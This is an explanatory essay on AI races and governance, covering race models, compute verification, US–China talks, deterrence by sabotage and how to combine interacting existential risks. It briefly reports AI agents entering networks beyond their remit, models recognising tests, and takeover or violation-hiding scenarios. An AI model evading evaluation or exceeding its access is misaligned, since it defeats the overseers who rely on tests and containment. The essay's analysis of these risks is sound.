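The effect of knowledge is less obvious. Suppose everyone can see that the leading team is ahead by 0.3, and *e* is 1. If the leader chose 50% safety, the runner-up could win by dropping to just under 20%, which would give it almost a 20% chance of success, compared with none if it let the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader must drop to 30% safety, where the runner-up could overtake only by abandoning safety. A close race therefore leaves almost no room for caution, while a visible lead of 0.8 would allow 80% safety.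 Between two teams, however, the lead averages only a third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%.

Extra rivals can, however, reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

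These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that only the first AI matters and that a team can always gain speed by giving up safety. In practice, an unreliable product also costs its maker money. But the model may be too optimistic in assuming that every team knows how dangerous its choices are, since real developers disagree enormously about this. A developer who wrongly believed there was no risk would see no danger in cutting precautions, and would be more likely to finish first.

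### What an agreement would need

In the model, an agreement on total safety could hold if inspectors caught enough cheats. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of detecting a team that drops to 80% safety, and they shut down its project if they do. The cheating team then succeeds with probability 0.54 × (1 − *d*), which is worse than keeping the promise once *d* is above about 8%. This low threshold is encouraging, but it assumes that inspectors act before the AI is finished and that somebody has the power to shut the project down. The second assumption is doubtful if the cheating team has nuclear weapons.

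Nuclear arms control worked partly because inspectors had large objects to count. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks uranium and plutonium in civilian programmes, since a bomb can't be built without them. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An agency could register the chips, visit the data centres and check records of how much computation each training run used.

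AI is harder to inspect than missiles. The same chips also do ordinary commercial work, so inspectors would have to recognise a forbidden training run without seeing a company's secrets. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching it being cut up, but a company that deletes a model may have kept a copy. Training methods also improve, so a treaty with a fixed limit on computing power would allow more and more capable systems. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years. Even if inspectors measured the computation perfectly, they would still have to find out whether the resulting model was safe, which is difficult when models can recognise signs that they are being tested.

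Enforcement against violators has a mixed record even for nuclear weapons. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions did not make it disarm. An AI agreement could threaten to cut a violator off from new chips, but that would have little effect on a country that made its own. The remaining parties could also punish the violator by resuming development themselves, but that would restart the race.

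Through inspections, each side would learn something about the other's progress, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues such knowledge can increase the danger. A treaty could limit what each side learns by having inspectors report only whether a site complies. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes trust harder to build. They favour measures that reduce hostility or the number of competitors, such as joint projects and common aims.

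### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

Nothing close to such an agreement exists. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to start official talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first talks took place that September during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides left chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

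Days later, the two presidents met in Washington and agreed to set up the channel and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them.

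By mid-November, neither the US nor the Chinese government had said who would staff the alert channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

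In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached records about individual patients. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether it was an accident or espionage. A prompt message from the United States could have helped, but only if those officials believed it.

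The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, so a delay of a few months is not unusual. But their leaders already understood which events could start a war, while American and Chinese officials still have to work out which events involving AI could do so. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for building a habit of talking before it is needed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, but expects distrust to make this difficult.

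At a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. On the same trip, they pledged to keep humans involved in military decisions. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Lawder and Chiacu. A working alert channel would lower the risk that an accident turns into a war, but it would not stop either country from neglecting safety to get ahead in AI.

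### The United Nations and the AI summits

China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, though it says it will keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN now has two bodies for this purpose. Its scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, warned in July of inadequate safeguards. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva that month, and Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes two days of discussion among governments, companies, academics and civil society. New co-chairs are preparing a second round, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges them to build it around the panel's findings.

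Neither body can order a country or company to do anything. The panel could still matter, because governments that disagree about the facts will struggle to agree on limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) compares it with the scientific bodies on climate change and biodiversity. In it, Tony Oweke, who used to represent developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues that such a panel loses authority if it neglects either scientific independence or political legitimacy. The climate precedent was slow, as governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, 27 years after the climate panel began work.

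A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising the potential for catastrophic harm. At Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. The next summit took place in New Delhi a year later. The emphasis moved from safety towards investment and wider access over these meetings, and none of them produced binding limits.

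Rival groups of countries may also be forming. China made AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Such partnerships could spread safety practices as well as Chinese technology, but if rival groups created institutions with different rules, a shared system of inspections would be harder to arrange.

### Chip controls, company talks and national laws

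The United States relies more on export controls than on agreements. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to develop their own chips. Lawder and Chiacu reported that the Commerce Department tightened its rules further in mid-November, including for chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. The US government also applied export controls to two of Anthropic's AI models in a June 2026 directive.

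In the race model, chip controls can increase safety by widening the leader's lead, but reduce it by raising enmity. Suppose everyone knows that one country leads by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can then maintain 60% safety. If controls widen the lead to 0.4 but raise enmity to 1, it can maintain only 40%. Whether real controls have made the race safer depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either. Control over the chip supply would also help enforce a future treaty, but Asia Times reports a consensus in China that more restrictions will push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, which would weaken that control.

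Companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but competition law may forbid it. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said safety work did not need to wait for one. The law has a sound purpose, since rivals who jointly hold back a product can raise prices, but a joint delay would also help the teams in the model. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance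 from regulators.

National and local laws are a partial substitute for international ones. Since August 2025, the European Union has placed duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, including foreign companies that sell there. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Three major bills in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, but Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) notes that none has become law. The enacted laws cover many of the leading developers, and a treaty could later build on the audits and incident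 reports they require. They do not bind a developer that works and sells elsewhere, so legislators who fear a foreign rival have a reason to keep them lenient.

### Racing so that a responsible state wins

Bessent has said that America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). People can hold this view even if they think AI is unsafe, because they may also think that someone will build a dominant system whatever happens and that a democracy would use it better.

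*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing before rejecting it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI that at least matches the best people at all mental work. Supporters of a race assume that AGI is feasible soon and would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. They also assume that a nation's security depends on who gets AGI and that a rival is already racing or soon will be. On these assumptions, the loser might face permanent rule by an authoritarian state.

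Opponents of slowing AI development can also argue that it would delay medical and economic benefits and might not improve safety. Alignment researchers need powerful models to study, and may need them as assistants. If safety research advances only as fast as the models do, slowing development would not help it catch up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma. A country's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, but both countries would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

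They object that these payoffs leave out most of the danger. They name five ways a race could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm: takeover by a misaligned system, misuse of an aligned one, a preventive war against whoever is ahead, a collapse from accumulated shocks, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. An alignment breakthrough would deal with only the first. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%, and eliminating the first would reduce it only to about 19%. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else.

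When the payoffs include the danger of racing, a country may do best by matching its rival. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2 and a race between both is worth 1, while mutual restraint is still worth 3 and restraint against a racing rival is still worth 0. If the rival races with probability *q*, restraint is worth 3 − 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2 − *q*, so restraint is better when *q* is below one half. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but consider such certainty implausible. A country's own behaviour also affects *q*, because a government that announces a race gives its rival a reason to join.

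This answers the claim that racing is always the better choice, but a government still has to estimate *q*, and its estimate will be high if it cannot check what the other side is doing. The disagreement therefore depends on verification. Supporters are also right that some safety research needs advanced models. That is a reason to build such models eventually, but it doesn't require building each one before researchers have understood the last.

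Bessent's own account weakens the case for urgency. In November he said that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. A lead in chips can be larger than a lead in models, but a country that is well ahead can still take more precautions without losing its place. If it uses the whole lead to go faster, being ahead does not make it safer.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that saw a rival trying to gain AI dominance would sabotage the project, perhaps first with a covert cyberattack on the training run and, if that failed, by bombing the data centre. Since every state could expect this, none would try to gain dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position. The paper recommends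 that states make it more stable, for instance by agreeing on how threats would escalate and building data centres far from cities.

A plan to sabotage rivals' attempts to build superintelligence needs less trust than a treaty, because each state relies on its own ability to do damage. The main difficulty is knowing when to act, since such an attempt, unlike a missile launch, could look much like ordinary AI development until late in the process. Suppose a government counts domination by its rival as a loss of 100 and war as a loss of 150, and thinks sabotage has a one in ten chance of starting a war. If sabotage would certainly stop the project, it makes sense when the chance of domination without it is above 15%. One adviser might put that chance at 10% and another at 30%, so whether the government risked war would depend on which adviser it believed.

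Fast progress would shorten the time for such a decision, and a state could hide its project or spread it over many sites. Sabotage might also damage the monitoring that keeps a dangerous model contained. Accidents could also be mistaken for attacks. In July, OpenAI's own agents spent days inside its networks before the company understood what was happening, and a government in the same position might have blamed a foreign power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are open to carefully designed deterrence alongside cooperation, but if deterrence failed, the result would be the preventive war on their list. Threats to computing centres are more credible against a few giant sites than against many small ones, so this form of deterrence could weaken as training methods improve.

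### Whether a global authority could become a tyranny

An agency strong enough to stop any country from building dangerous AI would need to be able to inspect data centres everywhere and enforce its decisions. Officials who controlled it could use the same powers to spy on opponents or suppress competing technology. If the agency were also the only body allowed to develop frontier AI, they might be impossible to remove. Since a permanent worldwide tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe, a badly designed agency could be as bad as the danger it was meant to prevent. An agency that cut the risk of an AI takeover from 10% to 4% would be worth having if it added a 2% risk of permanent tyranny, but not if it added 8%.

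Supporters of regulation reply that international inspection does not require a world government. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants in many countries without governing them. It reports violations, and states decide on the punishment through the UN Security Council. An AI agency could have a similarly narrow mandate, with courts to review its actions and a fixed date on which its powers lapse unless members renew them. However, the limits that keep such an agency from threatening anyone's freedom may also leave it too weak to stop a great power. If it relied on the Security Council for enforcement, any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could veto action against itself.

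Global tyranny could arise from an AI race as well as from an international authority. If the winner of the race did gain a decisive advantage, it would hold worldwide power with no treaty, court or expiry date to limit it. Anyone who fears global tyranny therefore has as much reason to object to racing as to a strong international agency. Agreements in which several states hold one another in check are a middle option, though enforcement would be somewhat slower.

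### How AI weakens governance

AI may make it harder for governments to cooperate when they most need to, for example by making evidence easier to forge. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader appeared to discuss rigging the vote, though nobody has shown that it changed the result. Under a treaty restricting AI, a government accused of running a secret data centre could dismiss genuine satellite images as fake, and a government that wanted to withdraw could fabricate images to justify leaving. Inspectors would need ways to prove where their evidence came from, and voters who no longer trusted any recording might disregard the proof.

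Power is also moving towards the organisations that own the most capable systems. Regulators depend on them for test results and often for expert staff. METR found that Anthropic's public account of its monitoring left out important examples. If tax revenue, jobs and military strength depended on a few companies, governments would find it harder to impose costly limits on them. Automation could also end rulers' dependence on citizens, as the accounts of gradual disempowerment describe. The LEAP panel's forecasts of authoritarian backsliding are also relevant because closed governments are harder for outsiders to check, and their own journalists and courts are less able to expose broken promises.

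The third problem is speed. Stanciuc's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (2026) reports UN Secretary-General António Guterres's warning that AI is advancing faster than governments can measure or regulate it. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Bengio said much the same when the panel released its findings. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first atomic bomb. If the whole AI industry worked 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, developers could do almost six years' worth of research at the pace without AI during three years of treaty talks, and the systems discussed at the start would be obsolete by the time anyone signed.

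Diplomats can partly allow for this by agreeing on a procedure for setting limits and leaving the numbers to a technical body that meets every few months, much as central banks set interest rates without a new law each time. AI could help inspectors search satellite images and chip records, and help small countries follow technical negotiations they lack the staff for. But each government would have to trust the AI that examined the evidence, and a misaligned system in that role could hide violations or invent them.

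## How to count risks that affect one another

Weak cooperation between states makes unaligned AI more likely, and AI can weaken cooperation in turn. Nuclear war, pandemics and cyberattacks have similar links with AI. Tables like Ord's still give each risk a separate percentage. Readers naturally add the percentages up, or ask how much safer the world would be without one of the risks. Both calculations can go wrong when one risk affects another, because the same catastrophe may be counted under two risks, and reducing one risk may change the probability of another.

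### Combining separate risks

Two dangers are independent if neither affects the chance of the other. If their probabilities are *a* and *b*, the chance that at least one happens is:

$$P = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

The formula multiplies the chances of escaping each danger and subtracts the result from 1. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies it to Ord's figures for dangers from new technology other than AI. These are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. Together they come to about 8%. Including Ord's 10% for AI in the same way gives nearly 18%, close to Ord's total of one in six.

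Real dangers are rarely independent. If two dangers have a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one is 19% if they are independent, 10% if they only ever happen together, and 20% if each rules out the other. Assuming independence therefore cannot make this estimate far wrong. The chance of both varies much more in relative terms. It is 1% if the dangers are independent, but can be anywhere from zero to 10%. This matters most for disasters that people could survive one at a time, such as a pandemic and a war.

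### When one danger feeds another

Consider an invented example. There is a 30% chance that cooperation between the great powers breaks down this century. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 15% if it does and 5% if it does not. If *B* is the breakdown and *C* the catastrophe:

$$P(C) = P(B)\,P(C \mid B) + P(\neg B)\,P(C \mid \neg B) = 0.30 \times 0.15 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.08$$

Preventing the breakdown would lower the AI risk from 8% to 5%, a reduction of 3 percentage points. Making AI safe would remove all 8 points. These reductions add up to 11 points, even though the total risk is only 8, because 3 of the points require both a breakdown and dangerous AI, so removing either cause prevents them. Similarly, if a lung cancer needed both smoking and asbestos to develop, avoiding either would have prevented it.

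The benefit of one remedy also depends on which others are already in place. If engineers first halved the AI risk in both situations, to 7.5% and 2.5%, the total would be 4%. Preventing the breakdown would remove only 1.5 percentage points.

In this example, 4.5 of the 8 points occur after a breakdown, so 56% of the AI catastrophes would happen when the great powers were not cooperating. Emergency planners who treated the two dangers as independent would expect only 30%, and would therefore underestimate how often a plan that relied on Washington and Beijing working together would fail.

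The 3-point gain also assumes that the breakdown causes the extra danger. Very fast AI progress might frighten governments into hostility and, separately, leave engineers less time for safety work. AI catastrophes would then be more common after a breakdown even if the breakdown caused none of them, and a treaty that preserved cooperation would gain less than 3 points. Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how hostility could make developers less careful, so some of the effect is probably causal, but nobody knows how much.

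### Risk factors and security factors

Ord calls a condition such as the breakdown a risk factor. Its opposite is a security factor, which *Existential risk factor* defines as a condition that lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe. To measure a factor, Ord imagines the world without it and asks how much the total risk would change.

In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of the century's existential risk. He puts that total risk at one in six, so the reduction would be about 1.7 percentage points, or about 17 times his figure for nuclear war itself. Most of the reduction would therefore have to come through other dangers, which the prospect of war increases because states that expect to fight build more weapons and cooperate less. 80,000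 Hours' *Great power conflict* estimates the existential risk directly due to war at between 0.05% and 2%. The top of that range exceeds Ord's estimate for direct and indirect effects combined.

Ord puts the direct existential risk from climate change at about 0.1%, and guesses that it adds between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor, largely because it strains relations between countries and uses up their capacity to solve other problems.

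Measuring factors this way lets people compare work on peace with work on asteroids, but Ord also considers the idea dangerous. Almost any good cause, including better education, might lower existential risk a little, so people could use this to justify whatever they already wanted to do. One more person may also achieve little by working on a large factor if thousands already work on it.

Indirect effects also tend to shrink along a chain. *Compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change raising international tensions, which then trigger an AI race. If climate change raised the chance of a breakdown in the invented example from 30% to 36%, the risk of an AI catastrophe would rise only from 8% to 8.6%. A breakdown adds 10 points to that risk, so a 6-point increase in the chance of a breakdown adds 6% of 10 points, or 0.6 points.

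### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula from national security to describe how such causes work together:

$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{consequence}$$

Threat covers those who might do harm, their intentions and their abilities. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets them succeed, and consequence is the damage that follows. In an attack on a hospital, the threat might be a criminal gang, the vulnerability an unpatched computer, and the consequence patients going without treatment.

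AI can increase all three. It gives attackers new abilities, and an autonomous system might itself become a threat. It makes important systems more complex and harder to understand, which creates weaknesses. It also speeds up events and connects systems that used to be separate, so a failure can spread before anyone responds. If AI raised each term by half, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high (1.5<sup>3</sup>). Lowering any term reduces the risk in the same proportion. Polio vaccination, for example, greatly reduced the danger without eliminating the virus, because it left far fewer people for the virus to infect.

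The federation treats the formula as a rule of thumb, since the three terms affect one another. Suppose threat and vulnerability are both 0.2 in calm years and both 0.8 in tense ones, and half of all years are tense. Each averages 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But the product is 0.04 in a calm year and 0.64 in a tense one, which averages 0.34. Multiplying the averages therefore understates the danger when threat and vulnerability rise together.

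Intelligent opponents also make risks harder to count because they can switch targets in response to defences. An attacker with a 40% chance of success against one power grid and 30% against another will choose the first. If the first grid's owner cuts that chance to 10%, the attacker will switch to the second, so the overall risk falls only to 30%. A misaligned system that could plan might do the same.

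Unaligned AI also makes threat and vulnerability harder to separate. A gap in a company's oversight is a vulnerability, but it may also allow a system to become a threat. Closing the gap would reduce both, and an analyst who estimated them separately could miss this.

### Maps of the links

Two international studies have asked people which dangers set off others. In one of them, *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked specialists which hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. They started from a list of 302 hazards that the UN's disaster-risk office had compiled with the International Science Council, and used 254 responses.

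The ten hazards with the most agreement that they could escalate included international armed conflict, deadly pandemics, nuclear weapons and infrastructure disruption. All 26 people who gave an opinion on armed conflict thought it could escalate, while opinion on flash floods split 38 to 39. This agreement does not measure the size of a hazard, since harmful algal blooms also made the top ten and few people would consider them as serious as nuclear war.

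Respondents pointed out that AI and climate change were missing from the original list of 302 hazards. Stauffer and colleagues describe both as processes that can create or amplify other hazards, much as RAND's researchers expect AI to amplify nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Stauffer and colleagues also count AI as an existential risk in its own right, so it belongs on the map twice, as a hazard and as a cause of other hazards.

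For its first Global Risk Report, the United Nations (2025) asked more than 1,100 people in government, business, academia and civil society across 136 countries to assess 28 risks and the connections between them. Geopolitical tensions had the most connections, and their link to large-scale war was the strongest of all. AI and other frontier technologies ranked 17th for importance and were not among the ten risks with the strongest links to others. Yet 42% of respondents expected these technologies to do serious harm to a large part of humanity between 2025 and 2031, the highest share for any risk in that period.

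The low ranking for AI's links seems to conflict with the earlier study, possibly because a technology that affects many dangers slightly may have no single strong link. The survey is also dated, since respondents answered in 2024, two years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, even though the report came out in July 2025, according to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*.

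The two studies agree that conflict between states is important, which supports Ord's choice of great-power war as a leading risk factor. But both record opinions about whether links exist, and neither estimates how much more likely an AI catastrophe becomes when relations between states collapse. The conditional formula can't be applied without that estimate.

### If AI sets off a nuclear war

If an AI warning system reports an attack that is not happening and a government responds with nuclear weapons, the deaths could count towards AI risk, nuclear risk or both. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates a hazard, or potential source of harm, from the event it leads to and that event's consequences. Here the AI system is the hazard and the launch is the event. The war would therefore appear under AI in a list organised by hazard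 and under nuclear war in a list organised by event.

The choice can reverse a ranking. In another invented example, the chance of an AI takeover is 2%, the chance of a nuclear war that AI sets off is 2%, and the chance of a nuclear war without AI's involvement is 3%. The example assumes for simplicity that no two of these can happen together, so the true total is 7%.

| How the list counts an AI-triggered nuclear war | AI | Nuclear war | Sum of the entries |
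|---|---|---|---|
| As nuclear war | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| As an AI catastrophe | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| As both | 4% | 5% | 9% |

The right choice depends on what the list is for. An official who stores food for survivors needs the 5% figure, because survivors need the same amount of food whatever caused the war. An official deciding whether to allow AI in warning systems needs to know the 2% chance of a war that AI sets off. Listing the war under both headings helps both officials, as long as nobody adds the two entries together.

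Risks from unaligned AI are also hard to list separately because most routes from AI to nuclear war do not require misalignment. A war that began with a faulty warning from an AI system would be an AI catastrophe, but not necessarily one caused by unaligned AI. A war between states that had become enemies during an AI race would be even harder to classify. Even if no AI system played any part in the fighting, the war would fit what Chin calls "second-order" harm, which results from an earlier effect, such as political collapse after AI causes mass unemployment.

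### AI that lowers other risks

McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from asteroids, supervolcanoes and dangerous new technologies. On that view, a complete account should include the disasters that AI prevents as well as those it causes.

Let *a* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, *b* the chance of a catastrophe from everything else, and *k* the share of that other risk that AI removes if it works as intended. The total is then:

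$$P = a + (1-a)(1-k)\,b$$

With *b* at 8%, an AI that removed half the other risk would lower the total only if its own risk was below about 4%. If it removed all the other risk, its own would still have to be below 8%. Ord's estimate for AI is 10%, so on these figures superintelligence would raise the total risk over one century. LEAP's median forecasts for rapid progress are 10% for AI and 15% for all causes, which suggests that experts expect little reduction in other risks.

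The comparison becomes more favourable to AI over longer periods. If other dangers carried an 8% risk in every century, the chance of a catastrophe from them within ten centuries would be about 57%. A safe superintelligence that ended them would be worth far more than in the one-century calculation. But some of the benefits do not require a superintelligence. Software that spots disease outbreaks in hospital records can reduce the risk of a pandemic without creating a risk of AI takeover.

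### When delay lowers the total risk

The choice between building superintelligence soon and waiting depends partly on how each risk grows with time. McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, accumulates every year that the world stays vulnerable to it. A step risk comes from a single dangerous transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Waiting ten years adds ten years of state risk, but people still face the step risk only once.

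If the risk of catastrophe in each period is a constant *r*, the chance of a catastrophe within *t* periods is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. A risk of 0.1% a century gives a 63% chance over a thousand centuries. *What is existential security* notes that even a very low yearly risk can make catastrophe almost certain if the risk never falls. Humanity's long survival suggests that natural risks are very low, but it isn't evidence that the risk from AI is low. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord points out that humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion.

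McAleese used Ord's figures to estimate that natural hazards, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics add about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. For AI, McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. On those numbers, delaying superintelligence by a year removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds. McAleese calls both guesses very uncertain, but delay could still remove more risk than it adds even if they were badly wrong.

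New technologies make the case for delay weaker. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers come to about 8% a century, far more than the state risks. McAleese suggests that hastening superintelligence might reduce the total if these dangers exceed the risk from AI. But comparing the two totals is not enough, because a delay changes only part of each. If *a*<sub>0</sub> is the risk from AI now, *a*<sub>1</sub> the risk after a year's delay and *s* the risk from everything else during that year, delay lowers the total when:

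$$a_0 - a_1 > s\,(1 - a_1)$$

If the other risks total 8% a century, spread evenly, and the risk from AI is 10%, delaying superintelligence by a year is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.08 percentage points. This assumes that a safe superintelligence would end the other risks.

The best length of delay may still be limited, because the easiest safety improvements probably come first. In a final invented example, AI's risk starts at 20%, each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk, and other dangers add 0.5% a year.

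| Years of delay | Risk from AI when built | Risk from other dangers while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 2.5% | 14.0% |
| 14 | 4.6% | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Waiting 14 years nearly halves the total risk, but waiting 50 years leaves it higher than not waiting. If research lowered AI's risk by only 2% of what remains each year, the first year of waiting would remove 0.4 percentage points of risk and add about the same amount, so there would be no reason to wait.

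A delay helps only if people use it well. McAleese warns of a "hardware overhang", in which chips become so cheap during a delay that many more groups can afford to build a superintelligence. More competitors would usually make a race more dangerous, so AI's risk could rise during the delay. A war in that period could have the same effect.

The other dangers also depend on what people delay. If companies stopped work on superintelligence but kept releasing models that could help design pathogens, the risk of an engineered pandemic could grow during the wait, though it might fall if they held back those models too. McAleese therefore favours slowing all the dangerous technologies together while speeding up protective ones, such as vaccines and alignment research. That would avoid exchanging one risk for another, but it would require more international cooperation than delaying AI alone.

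The calculation also treats superintelligence as a one-time step. If the first safe system did not prevent others from building unsafe ones, each new generation could add risk. Ten generations, each with an independent 1% risk, would carry a combined risk of nearly 10%. Safety methods that kept working for all ten would then be more valuable than extra time before the first.
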